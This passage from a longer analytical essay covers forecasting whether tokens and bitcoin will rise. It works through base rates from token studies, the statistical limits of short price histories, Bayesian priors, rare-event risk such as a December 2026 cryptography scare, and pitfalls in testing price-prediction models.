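Two studies have followed new tokens from a fixed starting point and kept dead tokens in the sample. One, by Jump Crypto, built its sample twice, once from each of two price-tracking services, and excluded coins that track the price of something else. It simulated buying about 2,000 of the 3,759 tokens that listed between mid-2013 and the end of 2021. Of those bought, 65% were below their purchase price in bitcoin after a month, 71% after a quarter and 84% after a year. The median return was −43% after a quarter and −78% after a year.

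The result didn't depend much on the exact entry rule. Jump Crypto varied the size threshold from $10 million to $100 million and let the buyer wait up to 28 days, and about 80% to 85% of tokens were still below their purchase price after a year. Returns over that year were also unrelated to Bitcoin's price, its recent volatility, the total value of the crypto market and the number of other new tokens at the time of purchase. A forecaster therefore gains little at this horizon by separating tokens launched in good markets from those launched in bad ones.

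The study's main weakness is its age. Its prices stop at the end of 2021, so only tokens bought by the end of 2020 have a full year of returns. One of its most successful monthly groups contained LUNA, which was a success after one year but lost almost all its value in May 2022, about two weeks after Jump Crypto published the study.

Blockworks Research's more recent *One in Twenty-Four* tracks 2,114 tokens between January 2020 and June 2026, each from the first month-end at which it was worth more than $50 million. The median token lost 97%. Of the 1,972 tokens with at least six months of history, 81 (4.1%) beat bitcoin. Of the 1,305 with at least two years, 22 (1.7%) did.

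These rates are much lower than Jump Crypto's 16%, partly because Blockworks Research measured each token up to June 2026, however long ago it had entered. A token from 2020 had more than six years to fall behind. Even when the firm ended the measurement in December 2024, a strong month for crypto, 82% of the tokens were already below their entry price in dollars and the median token had lost 81%.

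Both studies start tracking a token when it crosses a size threshold, which may distort the count. A token's market value usually crosses $50 million because its price has just risen, so the starting point could be a temporary high. Blockworks Research tested this by delaying the start. With a six-month delay, the median loss was 94% and 3.5% of tokens beat bitcoin. With a one-year delay, the median loss was 91% and 3.6% beat bitcoin. Tokens did not do much better from these later starting points, which suggests that the run-up before entry did not cause the poor results.

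Whether the run-up biases the base rate depends on the token being forecast. A reference class of tokens that have just crossed $50 million is right for a token that has just done so, because that token has had a run-up too, but it is a poorer match for one that has been worth $80 million for three years.

The number of tokens in these studies can also make a base rate look more precise than it is, because tokens tend to rise and fall together. From 2023 to 2026, the monthly returns of Blockworks Research's equal-weighted token index had a correlation of 0.78 with bitcoin's. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 2,000 tokens, that is equivalent to about 49 independent cases if ρ is only 0.02, and ten if it is 0.1. The value of ρ is unknown, and it should be low for tokens bought years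 apart. Still, a base rate of 16% from such data could plausibly be off by ten percentage points in a future market that behaves differently.

### Six base rates for one token

Suppose a token issued by a cryptocurrency exchange ends a month with a market value above $50 million for the first time, and a forecaster wants to predict whether it will beat bitcoin over the next 12 months. The forecaster could look up any of several base rates.

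| Reference class | What counts as a success | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth of US stocks | Beating the stock market over a year | 41.6% |
| Tokens in the 2020–21 boom | Beating bitcoin from February 2020 to November 2021 | 33% |
| Exchange tokens with two years of history | Beating bitcoin through June 2026 | 26% |
| New tokens, 2013–2021 (Jump Crypto) | Beating bitcoin over a year | 16% |
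| New tokens with six months of history (Blockworks Research) | Beating bitcoin through June 2026 | 4.1% |
| New tokens with two years of history (Blockworks Research) | Beating bitcoin through June 2026 | 1.7% |

The highest rate is about 24 times the lowest, although the token is the same in every row. Someone who wants to sell the token, or who despises it, would favor the class whose rate supports their view, so it helps to choose the class before looking at its base rate.

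The boom is the easiest row to reject, because no forecaster at the time could have known that it would last until November 2021, and so could not have placed a token in that class. Small stocks are a legitimate class but a distant one, because their holders usually own a share of a business with some revenue, which most tokens don't offer.

Of the remaining four reference classes, only Jump Crypto's matches both the horizon and the unit, so 16% is a natural starting point. However, its tokens are old, and the newer ones in the Blockworks Research sample seem to have done worse. Their 4.1% rate is a reason to go somewhat below 16%, perhaps to 12%. It can't simply replace the 16%, because it covers longer periods and volatile assets fall further behind as time passes.

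The exchange connection pulls the other way. Seven of 27 exchange tokens beat bitcoin over two years or more, against 15 of the 1,278 other tokens with that much history. Blockworks Research points to a plausible reason, which is that exchanges earn fees and often spend part of them buying back their own tokens. But 27 is a small number. Even if the tokens were independent, a count of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 45%. Exchange tokens also stood out after the firm had compared many categories, and whoever compares enough categories will find one that did well by luck. (In the firm's favor, its author had set out to study buybacks before he saw the results.)

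One way to blend a narrow class with a broad one is to treat the broad class as if it supplied k extra cases:

blended rate = (k × broad rate + successes in the narrow class) / (k + cases in the narrow class)

The more a forecaster thinks differences between categories are noise, the larger k should be. With a broad rate of 1.7% and seven successes in 27, the blended rate is 19% for k = 10, 13% for k = 30 and 7% for k = 100. So even a forecaster who strongly doubts that the category is informative should give an exchange token a probability about four times the broad rate over this long horizon.

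No formula applies this adjustment to a single year. Multiplying 12% by four would give 48%, which is hard to believe when only 26% of exchange tokens succeeded over the longer horizon and only one in three tokens of any kind succeeded in a historic boom. A forecaster could crudely average the two closest classes, giving more weight to the larger one, which matches the question. Giving 70% weight to Jump Crypto's 16% and 30% to the exchange tokens' 26% produces 19%. I would not be surprised if a careful forecaster answered anywhere between 10% and 25%, but a seller who claims 60% would need strong evidence about this particular token.

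### Whether bitcoin belongs to any class

Bitcoin's supporters often object that none of these counts apply to it, because it was the first cryptocurrency, is by far the largest, and is not issued by a company. From January 2020 to June 2026 it gained 731%, while Blockworks Research's equal-weighted index of other tokens lost 53%. A bitcoin forecast based on the base rate for new tokens would have been badly wrong.

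The objection is correct that new tokens are a poor reference class for bitcoin, which is worth more than a trillion dollars. But bitcoin can still have a reference class. Every asset is unique in some respect, and the assets in a class only need to share the features that affect the forecast.

Size is one such feature. Mukherjee and Moore's *Beyond the Hype* studied the 176 cryptocurrencies whose average market value exceeded $1 billion in at least one month between April 2013 and March 2023. By the end of that period, 50 of them (28%) were still above $1 billion and 37 had fallen below $100 million, so reaching a large size did not protect most of them from decline. Among the 29 that run their own base network, as bitcoin does, 19 were still above $1 billion. This class is an imperfect guide to prices because a coin's market value can grow when its issuer creates more coins, even while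 the price falls, and because bitcoin is many times larger than nearly everything else in the group.

Large and volatile stocks are another possible reference class. The Czech National Bank's comparison of bitcoin with Nvidia and Tesla is useful for volatility but not for a base rate, because those companies are famous for having risen. Bessembinder's whole population of stocks is a safer source. Its monthly returns had a standard deviation of 18.1%, about the same as bitcoin's since 2020, although that figure combines calm companies with very volatile ones. Over a year, 47.9% of the smallest stocks and 65.0% of the largest rose. Bitcoin resembles the small stocks in volatility and the large ones in size, so its chance of a rise based on this class is somewhere between the two figures. The crypto class suggests a lower chance.

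For bitcoin, a base rate improves little on the coin flip because the reference classes disagree and none fits well. The forecaster ends up near 50%, with a wide margin on either side. This is a limit of the method, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of a rise. If bitcoin resembled nothing else, a forecaster would have only its own short price history to go on.

### When base rates change

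A base rate drawn from the past can be a poor guide if the class of assets it describes is changing. In Bessembinder's 2026 study of a century of American stocks, the share that beat Treasury bills over a decade averaged 61.2% in the first six decades but only 47.9% in the last four. He attributes part of the decline to the many young, small companies that listed in the 1970s and 1980s and did not survive.

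Outcomes for tokens have changed much faster. Blockworks Research grouped tokens by the year they first passed $50 million. It estimated that 18% of the 2020 group had lost at least 90% of their entry price within 24 months, compared with 70% of the 2021 group and 86% of the 2024 group.

Many tokens from 2024 were less than 24 months old when the data ended in June 2026. Leaving them out would waste information, and counting them as survivors would understate the failure rate. The firm used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who joined a trial recently. It calculates the share of tokens under observation that avoided a 90% loss in each month, then multiplies the monthly shares together. If 10 of 100 tokens fail in the first month, and 5 of the 50 still under observation fail in the second, the estimated survival rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the failure rate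 is 19%, even though half the tokens contributed only one month of data. The method assumes that the newest tokens will fail at the same rate as slightly older ones, so it may underestimate failures if each new group is worse than the last.

Timing explains some of the rise from 18% to 70%. Tokens from 2020 spent much of their first two years in a boom, while those from 2021 soon faced the crash of 2022. Timing can't explain all of it, because tokens have also done worse relative to bitcoin. After adjusting for bitcoin's movements, Blockworks Research found that its token index gained 1.3% a month through 2022 and lost 5.5% a month after that. Large temporary gains also became less common. About half of the 2020 tokens traded at five times their entry price at some point, compared with 3.9% of those that entered from 2023 onward.

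A forecaster can give recent groups more weight, but the base rate then reflects fewer market conditions. For a new token in late 2026, the 2024 group is a better guide than the 2020 group, and an average of all the years would be too optimistic unless there is another boom like the one in 2021. Extending the trend is riskier, because early losses have not moved steadily in one direction. Three months after entry, 10.3% of the 2024 tokens had lost 90%, compared with 8.3% of the 2025 tokens and 13.5% of the earliest 2026 tokens.

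## What a short price history can and cannot show

A forecaster can estimate an asset's volatility fairly well from a few months of prices. Drift is much harder to estimate from prices alone, even with all of bitcoin's history, and a forecast of a rise over a year or more depends on drift.

### Why more frequent prices do not help

The economist Robert Merton explained this difference in an appendix to *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980). Suppose a coin rises from $10 to $110 in four years. Its log returns add up to ln(110/10), because every price between the first and the last cancels out. Dividing by four gives an average log return of 60% a year, however many prices an analyst has from those four years.

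Over T years, chance moves the total log return by about σ√T, where σ is the annual volatility. Dividing by T gives the standard error of that yearly average, σ/√T. If the coin's volatility is 80%, the standard error after four years is 80%/√4 = 40 percentage points. The true average could easily be 20% or 100%, and zero is only one and a half standard errors below the estimate.

Volatility is different because every return, however short the interval, adds information about the size of a typical move. With n returns, the error in σ is about σ/√(2n), which shrinks as the analyst samples prices more often. The table applies both formulas to the same four years.

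| Prices used | Number of returns | Error in volatility | Error in average log return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4 | 28 points | 40 points |
| Weekly | 208 | 3.9 points | 40 points |
| Daily | 1,461 | 1.5 points | 40 points |
| Hourly | about 35,000 | 0.3 points | 40 points |

The volatility errors would be larger in practice, because real returns have fat tails and volatility changes over time. Measuring returns over short intervals also adds error when the last trade is old. If a stock last traded at 3 p.m. and the analyst treats that price as the 4 p.m. close, a weekly return is hardly affected, but Merton calculated that the estimated variance for a six-hour trading day would be almost 17% off. A token that trades only a few times a day constantly has this problem.

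Statisticians usually want an estimate to be at least two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck. For an asset with an average annual log return of m and an annual volatility of σ, that takes (2σ/m)² years of prices. This comes to 64 years for a coin with an average return of 20% and a volatility of 80%, and 16 years for a stock index with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 16%. Even after that many years, the estimate has only a 50% chance of being at least two standard errors from zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 129 years for the coin and about 32 for the index.

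Merton described estimates of expected return taken directly from past returns as "subject to so much error as to be almost useless". He had 52 years of American stock prices, from 1926 to 1978, with an average volatility of 20.4%. Stocks beat Treasury bills by 8.15% a year, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2.5% to 14%. He fitted three theories of expected returns to the data, which gave average estimates of 8.3%, 10.4% and 12.0% a year, and thought it unlikely that the actual returns could rule out any of them.

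The average depends only on the first and last prices, so it is also sensitive to the choice of start date. In an amateur analysis of hourly bitcoin prices up to mid-January 2014 (stolfilocal, 2014), the trend was upward if the data began on September 1, 2013, flat if they began on November 22, and steeply downward if they began a week later. Changing the start date barely affected the volatility estimate.

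One argument stolfilocal considered for keeping a trend anyway is that a lasting outside cause, such as more merchants accepting bitcoin, could produce a real one, which a longer record would measure better. But a constant upward trend eventually outgrows any amount of volatility, so a rise becomes almost certain over a long enough period, which stolfilocal found implausible. For example, the coin that rose an average of 60% a year would have a 99% chance of being higher in ten years, an estimate based on only two prices four years apart.

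### Records that look longer than they are

Cutting a short price record into overlapping periods makes it look longer than it is. Four years of daily prices contain about 1,100 one-year periods if a new one starts every day, but these periods overlap, so they are not independent. Suppose the price rose in 75% of them. If they were independent, the error in that percentage would be about 1.5 points, and 75% would be overwhelming evidence that the asset tends to rise.

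But these periods overlap, like the ten-year periods in the stock counts, so a single crash can affect a year of starting dates. For a price whose log returns average zero, the actual standard error is about 23 percentage points. The 1,100 periods contain as much information as four or five independent years, so a result of 75% is only about one standard error above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

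Bitcoin's "four-year cycle" has a similar weakness. Bitcoin's software halves the number of new coins it issues roughly every four years, and many holders believe that the price booms and crashes on the same schedule. A chart may contain almost 6,000 daily prices but only four cycles.

Four cycles can easily agree by chance. If every year were an independent coin flip, the first year of the cycle would have a 1/8 chance of going the same way all four times, and so would the second, third and fourth years. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%. Trying different starting months as well, or counting from the peak instead of the halving, gives even more chances to find such a pattern.

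People sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession to turn a streak of price rises into a probability. After s successes in n trials, the rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four rises in four cycles would therefore give an 83% chance of a rise in the next cycle.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the trials are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Suppose that on each of 1,000 consecutive days, a cryptocurrency's price was higher than it had been four years earlier. If each day counts as a separate trial, the rule gives a 99.9% chance that the price will rise over a future four-year period. But those 1,000 comparisons cover less than seven years in total, which is fewer than two separate four-year periods. The rule gives only 67% after one successful trial and 75% after two.

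Laplace's rule also assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start. That suits a process nobody knows anything about, but competition between traders makes a 95% chance of a rise much less plausible than a 55% chance. The rule is equivalent to using a broad rate of 50% and only k = 2 extra cases in the formula for blending a broad base rate with a narrow one. Raising k to 20 lowers the estimate after four rises out of four from 83% to 58%.

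### Assets that people notice because they rose

People seldom ask whether an obscure coin will go up unless it has already gone up a lot. The rise that drew their attention also makes the coin's price history flattering.

If a thousand coins move independently, each with an annual volatility of 80% and an expected log return of zero, the luckiest will typically average a log return of about 130% a year over four years. Its price will then have multiplied by almost 180. Investors will hear about that coin and look for reasons for its success, though its chance of rising over the next year is still 50%. Survivorship bias does not explain this, because all thousand coins still trade and the lucky coin's record is complete and accurate.

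Bitcoin's record is harder to attribute to luck. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* reports that one dollar invested in bitcoin at the end of 2013 grew to about $160 by September 2025, an average log return of 43% a year for 11.7 years. At 62% annual volatility, the standard error of that average is 18 percentage points, so the average is 2.4 standard errors above zero. An asset with a true average of zero would do this well about one time in 120. Bitcoin was more volatile before 2020, so the chance of such a result by luck is somewhat higher than that.

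Bitcoin's record is some evidence of a positive drift, but weaker than the 2.4 standard errors imply, because the one-in-120 chance ignores how many other assets investors could have picked. Among the almost 48,000 listed and inactive coins in the same dataset, luck alone could produce hundreds of records that good. A fair comparison would use a smaller pool, since most of those coins are much younger and bitcoin was already the best-known cryptocurrency in 2013. Nobody can say exactly how large that pool should be, but it would perhaps include other novel assets that might have caught on and didn't.

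A simple precaution is to start the price record on the day the forecaster first noticed the asset. Someone who heard of a coin in May because it had tripled since January would count only from May. The remaining record may be too short to show anything about drift, but the earlier rise no longer distorts it.

### Combining the record with a prior

Bayesian estimation combines a short price record with a prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the record, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. This can work better than either believing the record or ignoring it. The prior has a central value and a spread, and the spread measures uncertainty in the prior as the error does in the data.

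For the coin that rose from $10 to $110, suppose the prior for the average log return is 0% with a spread of 20 points. The record gives 60% with an error of 40 points. The weight on the record is the squared spread of the prior divided by the sum of the two squares:

20² / (20² + 40²) = 400 / 2,000 = 0.2

The prior gets the remaining weight of 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 60% = 12% a year. Four years of prices have reduced the forecaster's uncertainty only slightly, from 20 points to 20 × √0.8, or about 18 points.

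The chance of a rise over the next year depends on this estimate of 12 points, the coin's volatility of 80 points and the remaining uncertainty of 18 points about the average. The volatility and uncertainty combine to √(80² + 18²) = 82 points, so the estimated probability of a rise is Φ(12/82), or about 56%. A forecaster who treated the recorded average of 60 points as exact would get Φ(60/80), or 77%.

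A prior of zero is fairly generous, even for a coin that rose elevenfold. At 80% volatility, σ²/2 is 32 points, so an average log return of zero means that the expected price grows by about 32% a year. One way to justify that figure is to apply the reward for risk in Merton's stock data. Stocks beat Treasury bills by about 0.4 percentage points for each point of volatility, and at that rate a coin with 80% volatility would have an expected return of 32% above cash. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* found broadly similar rewards for risk in crypto and stocks, although its evidence for crypto also comes from a short record.

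The spread of 20 points is a matter of judgment. It means the forecaster is about 95% sure that the coin's true average is between −40% and +40%. At +40%, the median price would rise 55-fold in a decade, so the prior allows for very large gains.

Other forecasters could reasonably choose different priors for the same coin.

| Prior average | Prior spread | Weight on the record | Estimated average log return | Chance of a rise over a year |
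|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 0.02 | 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 10 points | 0.06 | 4% | 52% |
| 0% | 20 points | 0.20 | 12% | 56% |
| 0% | 40 points | 0.50 | 30% | 64% |
| 0% | 80 points | 0.80 | 48% | 71% |
| +20% | 20 points | 0.20 | 28% | 63% |
| −32% | 20 points | 0.20 | −14% | 43% |

The last row is for somebody who starts out believing that the coin's expected price won't grow. That person and the forecaster in the third row agree on every price in the record, but one thinks a fall is more likely and the other a rise. Four years of data can't settle their disagreement. If the coin kept the same average for 16 years, the error would fall to 20 points and the record would get half the weight.

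Only the row with a spread of 80 points comes near the face-value answer of 77%. A forecaster with that prior thinks it quite ordinary for an asset to average 80% a year. At that rate, its median price would multiply by about 3,000 in a decade. Taking a short record at face value implies an even wider prior.

The prior also corrects for selection, provided it describes the whole pool of assets before anyone knew which would rise. In the thousand-coin example, every true average is zero, so the right prior has no spread and the luckiest coin's record gets no weight. A prior based on famous winners would not correct for selection.

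Bitcoin's longer record gets more weight. Its average is 43% with an error of 18 points, which gives it a weight of 0.55 against the prior of 0% with a spread of 20 points. The resulting estimate is 24%, and the chance of a rise over the next year is about 65%. If the forecaster instead centers the prior on −30%, because most cryptocurrencies have done badly, the chance is 56%. The data up to September 2025 therefore support a chance somewhat above one half, but not close to certainty.

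### Events that no history contains

From 1954 until August 1976, Mexico kept the peso at 12.5 to the dollar. Banks paid more interest on pesos than on dollars, and for years anybody who held pesos seemed to earn the difference without risk. Then the government let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value within weeks. In what economists call the peso problem, investors who fear a rare disaster demand extra return for bearing the risk, and a record that ends before the disaster includes the extra return but not the loss.

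If an asset has a 5% chance each year of becoming worthless, its price must grow by 5.3% in each year it survives for holders to break even on average. An analyst whose data covers only those years would mistake that 5.3% for profit.

A long run of good years does little to rule out such a risk. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 72% chance of not happening in 16 years, and one with a 5% yearly chance has a 44% chance. Sixteen years without the event, the length of bitcoin's record, would be surprising by the usual standard, a probability below 5%, only if the yearly chance exceeded about 17%.

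Bitcoin came closer to a disaster of this kind in December 2026. Its owners authorize payments with digital signatures, so anyone who could forge them could steal coins. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged organizations to move to stronger encryption and cited recent discoveries by AI laboratories, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). Bitcoin fell almost 14% the next day before recovering some of the loss, according to *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). By the morning of December 5 it was below $42,000, its lowest price since January 2024, according to *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026).

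Later that day, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The statement did not cause the crash, which had already happened, and the price rose afterward. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report that relays figures from the news site CoinDesk, describes a rebound from about $41,400 to $44,600, which left bitcoin down about 25% on the week. It adds that there was no public evidence that AI had broken bitcoin's cryptography.

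The two companies say the weaknesses "have always existed". If any of them affect bitcoin, the danger was there throughout its price history, but no analysis of that history could have found it, because the price began to reflect the danger only when traders heard about it.

The size of the fall was less unusual than its cause. A 25% drop is about three standard deviations of bitcoin's weekly changes since 2020. If those changes followed a normal distribution, a drop this large would happen roughly once every ten years, but bitcoin has extreme moves more often than that. A forecaster with a good volatility estimate could therefore have allowed for a week this bad without knowing anything about cryptography.

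The fall is only a rough guide to how much more likely traders thought a disaster had become, because other things had changed too. If nothing else had changed and traders believed that forged signatures would make bitcoin worthless, a 25% fall would mean they thought its chance of survival had dropped by a quarter, for example from 95% to 71%. But Cabral notes that bitcoin had been sliding since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October, and BNN Bloomberg quotes an analyst who said investors were already cautious because they expected interest rates to rise. 凤凰网 reports that exchanges also forcibly closed more than $4.48 billion of crypto bets within 24 hours. About four fifths were bets on a rise, and closing them pushed the price down further.

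The crash also lowered bitcoin's average log return since the end of 2013, from 43% a year at the September 2025 price of about $110,000 to 32% a year at $44,600. With the prior centered on 0%, this reduces the chance of a rise over the next year from 65% to 61%.

That 61% still makes no separate allowance for a disaster that has yet to happen. A forecaster can add one by splitting the future into two cases. If q is the chance of a successful attack on bitcoin's signatures within the year, and a rise would have only a 5% chance after one, then

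P(rise) = (1 − q) × 61% + q × 5%

The result is 58% with q = 5% and 50% with q = 20%. These figures may be slightly too low, because a price that already reflects the risk should rise faster than usual if no attack happens.

Estimating q requires evidence from outside the price chart, such as what cryptographers know about the weaknesses and how quickly bitcoin's developers can replace its signatures. The speed of replacement may matter more. Tangermann quotes an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein who described bitcoin's price as a bet on whether the upgrade will arrive before quantum computers do, and who was optimistic that it would. 凤凰网 reports a less reassuring estimate from Standard Chartered's head of digital asset research, who thinks about two million bitcoins sit in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. He thinks the problem can be solved, but that a fix is harder to coordinate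 because nobody is in charge of bitcoin.

Rare events can also raise the price. Bitcoin's price history has no year in which several large central banks bought it for their reserves, but a forecaster who thinks such purchases are likely can add them to the forecast in the same way, with a stated probability.

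## Whether models and signals beat the coin flip

Base rates and a short price history give a large, volatile asset about a 50% chance of rising. A model or trading signal might give a better forecast. Researchers have tried to predict bitcoin's price in hundreds of papers, with reported accuracy ranging from no better than chance to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from how they tested their models.

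Economists met the same problem with exchange rates. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic models with the naive forecast that the rate would not change. According to *Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026), the naive forecast was more accurate at horizons of one to twelve months, even though the models had information that no real forecaster could have. A model that predicts a currency from interest rates, for example, normally needs a forecast of those rates, but Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual future values. Other economists have replicated the finding many times, and "no change" is now the standard benchmark for a new model.

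### What a fair test requires

The right benchmark depends on what the model predicts. In a survey of 23 bitcoin studies, *Bitcoin Price Prediction: Peer-Reviewed Evidence and Social Media Discourse*, Baquero (2026) compares price forecasts with today's price, return forecasts with a return of zero, and up-or-down calls with a random walk, which in practice means a coin flip. Sellers of prediction tools often advertise 95% to 99% accuracy, but they usually mean that the predicted price was within a few percent of the actual one. At 62% annualized volatility, bitcoin moves about 2.6% on an average day, so using today's price as tomorrow's forecast is about 97% accurate by this measure, even though it doesn't predict whether the price will rise or fall.

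An unsuitable score can hide the same problem. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment* (Haroon, 2026) tested a neural network trained on hourly prices and Reddit posts to predict whether bitcoin would rise over the next three or six hours. Its main result was an F1 score of 0.55, against 0.50 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted rises that happened with the share of actual rises that the model predicted, so it favors models that often predict a rise. The price rose in about 51% of the three-hour test cases, so always predicting a rise would have scored 0.68. The network's accuracy was 51.2% at three hours and 48.4% at six, no better than a coin flip.

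A fair test must also be out of sample, which is easy to get wrong when forecasts overlap. In *Forecasting Bitcoin price direction with random forests*, Basher and Sadorsky (2022) predicted whether bitcoin's price would be higher up to 20 days later by averaging the votes of 500 decision trees. They trained the model on a random 70% of days and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose with the horizon, from 76% at five days to 92% at 20.

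Suppose a test day is June 10 and the training data include June 9. The 20-day returns from those two dates share 19 of their 20 days, so their correlation is 0.95. Even if the price is a random walk, two returns with that correlation have the same sign 90% of the time (the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation). A model can therefore reach 90% accuracy by recognizing the neighboring day and copying its outcome.

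| Days ahead | Copying the neighboring day, on a random walk | Basher and Sadorsky, random split | Basher and Sadorsky, rolling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 76% | – |
| 10 | 86% | 87% | 83% |
| 15 | 88% | 91% | – |
| 20 | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Basher and Sadorsky acknowledged that random splits can mislead and added the rolling check, which trains the model only on earlier days. But on June 10, nobody can know whether the price will rise over the 20 days from June 9, so a valid test has to leave a gap as long as the forecast horizon between the training data and the test day. They don't describe one. The match with the copying rule suggests that overlap explains most of their accuracy, though the table alone isn't enough to prove it.

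Even a clean test may cover only one kind of market. A model that learned to predict rises would have looked skilled in 2017 and useless in 2018. Baquero recommends at least three separate test periods, covering rising, falling and flat markets. Of the 23 studies in the survey, only one, which Baquero co-wrote, used several separate periods.

Trading costs can also erase the profit from a forecast. Trading on a signal that is right 55% of the time earns 10% of the average price move per trade, if right and wrong calls involve moves of equal size. That is about 0.26% for a daily bitcoin forecast and 0.05% for an hourly one. A trader who pays 0.05% to buy and 0.05% to sell keeps some of the daily profit but loses money on the hourly signal. Basher and Sadorsky cite a 2021 study by Jaquart and co-authors in which a strategy based on forecasts of up to an hour earned as much as 39% a month before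 costs but lost money after them.

Finally, a model may have smaller errors than its benchmark by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test checks for this by comparing two forecasts date by date. For each date, the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's. If the two are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero, so the test divides their average by its standard error:

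DM = average difference in squared error / standard error of that average

With many test dates, two equally good forecasts would give a DM statistic beyond about ±2 only one time in 20. If a model's squared error is lower by 0.03 on average and the standard error of that difference is 0.02, DM is 1.5 in size, and the difference could reasonably be luck. The standard error needs a correction if the forecasts cover overlapping periods. The same test works for probability forecasts, with each date's Brier score as the error.

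### How much a weak signal is worth

Researchers often report R², the share of the variation in returns that a model explains, instead of a hit rate. Out of sample, R² is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the benchmark's, so it is negative if the model does worse than the benchmark.

A forecast that explains a share R² of the variation has a correlation of √R² with the actual return, provided that the forecasts are neither too bold nor too timid. If forecasts and returns also follow bell curves centered on zero, the same-sign formula gives

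hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

| R² | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 2.7% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

The 2.7% row comes from Yae and Tian's (2022) study of daily returns, which Baquero describes. They tested a wide range of predictors of bitcoin, Ethereum and Ripple returns, including trading volume and investor attention. Well-known predictors that had worked in sample failed on new data. The best out-of-sample result for bitcoin, an R² of 2.7%, came from bitcoin's changing correlation with the stock market.

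The hit rate depends on the square root of R², so a tiny R² can still be useful. An R² of 1% raises the hit rate by three percentage points. The same formula makes very high hit rates hard to believe. To correctly predict the direction of 90% of 20-day moves, a model would have to explain about 90% of their variation, more than 30 times the share in Yae and Tian's best daily result.

Converting explained variation into a hit rate works only for forecasts made before the return. According to *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class*, growth in the number of new users explains about 8% of the variation in cryptocurrency returns, which would convert to a hit rate of 59%. But prices react sharply in the week when the new users appear and do not drift afterward, so a forecaster who waits for the user count is too late. Baquero and Menezes found that the price may even usually move first. Changes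 in bitcoin's price predicted later changes in the number of addresses and transactions better than the reverse, and the link was strongest at a delay of about two months.

### The best of many useless rules

A trader might buy bitcoin whenever its average price over a short period exceeds its average over a longer one by some margin. With ten choices for each period and ten for the margin, there are 1,000 versions of this rule. A computer can backtest each one, or test it on past prices, in a few seconds.

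Suppose 1,000 forecasting rules are all useless and make independent coin-flip calls on 250 days. Each rule's hit rate has a standard deviation of 50/√250, or 3.2 percentage points. The best of ten such rules will typically be right on about 55% of days, the best of 100 on 58% and the best of 1,000 on 60%. Over the next 250 days, the winner's expected hit rate is 50%. Anyone who sees only the winning backtest cannot tell that the rule was selected from many useless ones.

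Bailey and colleagues named this problem backtest overfitting in 2014 and showed that the risk of a spurious success grows quickly with the number of versions tried. Readers can correct for this if the researcher reports that number. A hit rate of 57% over 250 days would be fairly strong evidence for one rule chosen in advance, but the best of 1,000 independent rules would need more than 62%. In practice, the versions tested resemble each other, so the threshold is somewhat lower.

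Holding back some data for a final test helps only if the researcher uses it once. Someone who adjusts the forecasting rule after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same data is using that data to choose the rule. Publication can also favor lucky results, even if every researcher is careful. If 100 teams each test one useless model and journals print the most impressive results, readers see the models that did best by chance.

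### Hours and days

The best evidence that bitcoin's direction is predictable is for forecasts one day ahead. Baquero reports that Gradojevic and co-authors (2023) fed technical indicators (summaries of past prices and trading volume) into the same kind of decision-tree model that Basher and Sadorsky used. They retrained it as new data arrived and tested it only on later prices. It beat the random walk by a statistically significant margin for daily forecasts, but no model did so for hourly forecasts. Their data run from 2015 to 2019, when the market was younger, so the result may no longer hold.

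Later studies disagree. Puoti and co-authors (2024) tested 12 models that used only each coin's own price history. On cryptocurrency prices from 2020 to 2023, naive forecasts beat the complex ones at one, seven and 30 days ahead. Arain and Snudden (2025) added 12 outside predictors, such as the dollar's exchange rate, to daily forecasts from October 2021 to February 2024. Most of the predictors were right about 50% of the time and the best about 57%. If all 12 were useless, the best would rarely be right more than 55% of the time over some 600 trading days, so part of its advantage is probably real. Only two of the 12 produced significant trading profits, and only when prices were swinging widely.

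Saidd (2026) ran a much larger test of neural networks in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*. It covered nine designs and 12 assets (four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices), with forecasts for the next four and 24 hours. Each design had the same tuning budget, and Saidd trained every final model three times from different random starting points. The test took 918 runs, 270 for tuning and 648 for the final comparison.

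Some designs predicted price levels clearly better than others, and the ModernTCN design had the smallest error in 18 of 24 comparisons. None could predict whether prices would rise or fall: the average hit rate was 50.08%, and the averages for each design, asset class and horizon were all between 49.6% and 50.9%.

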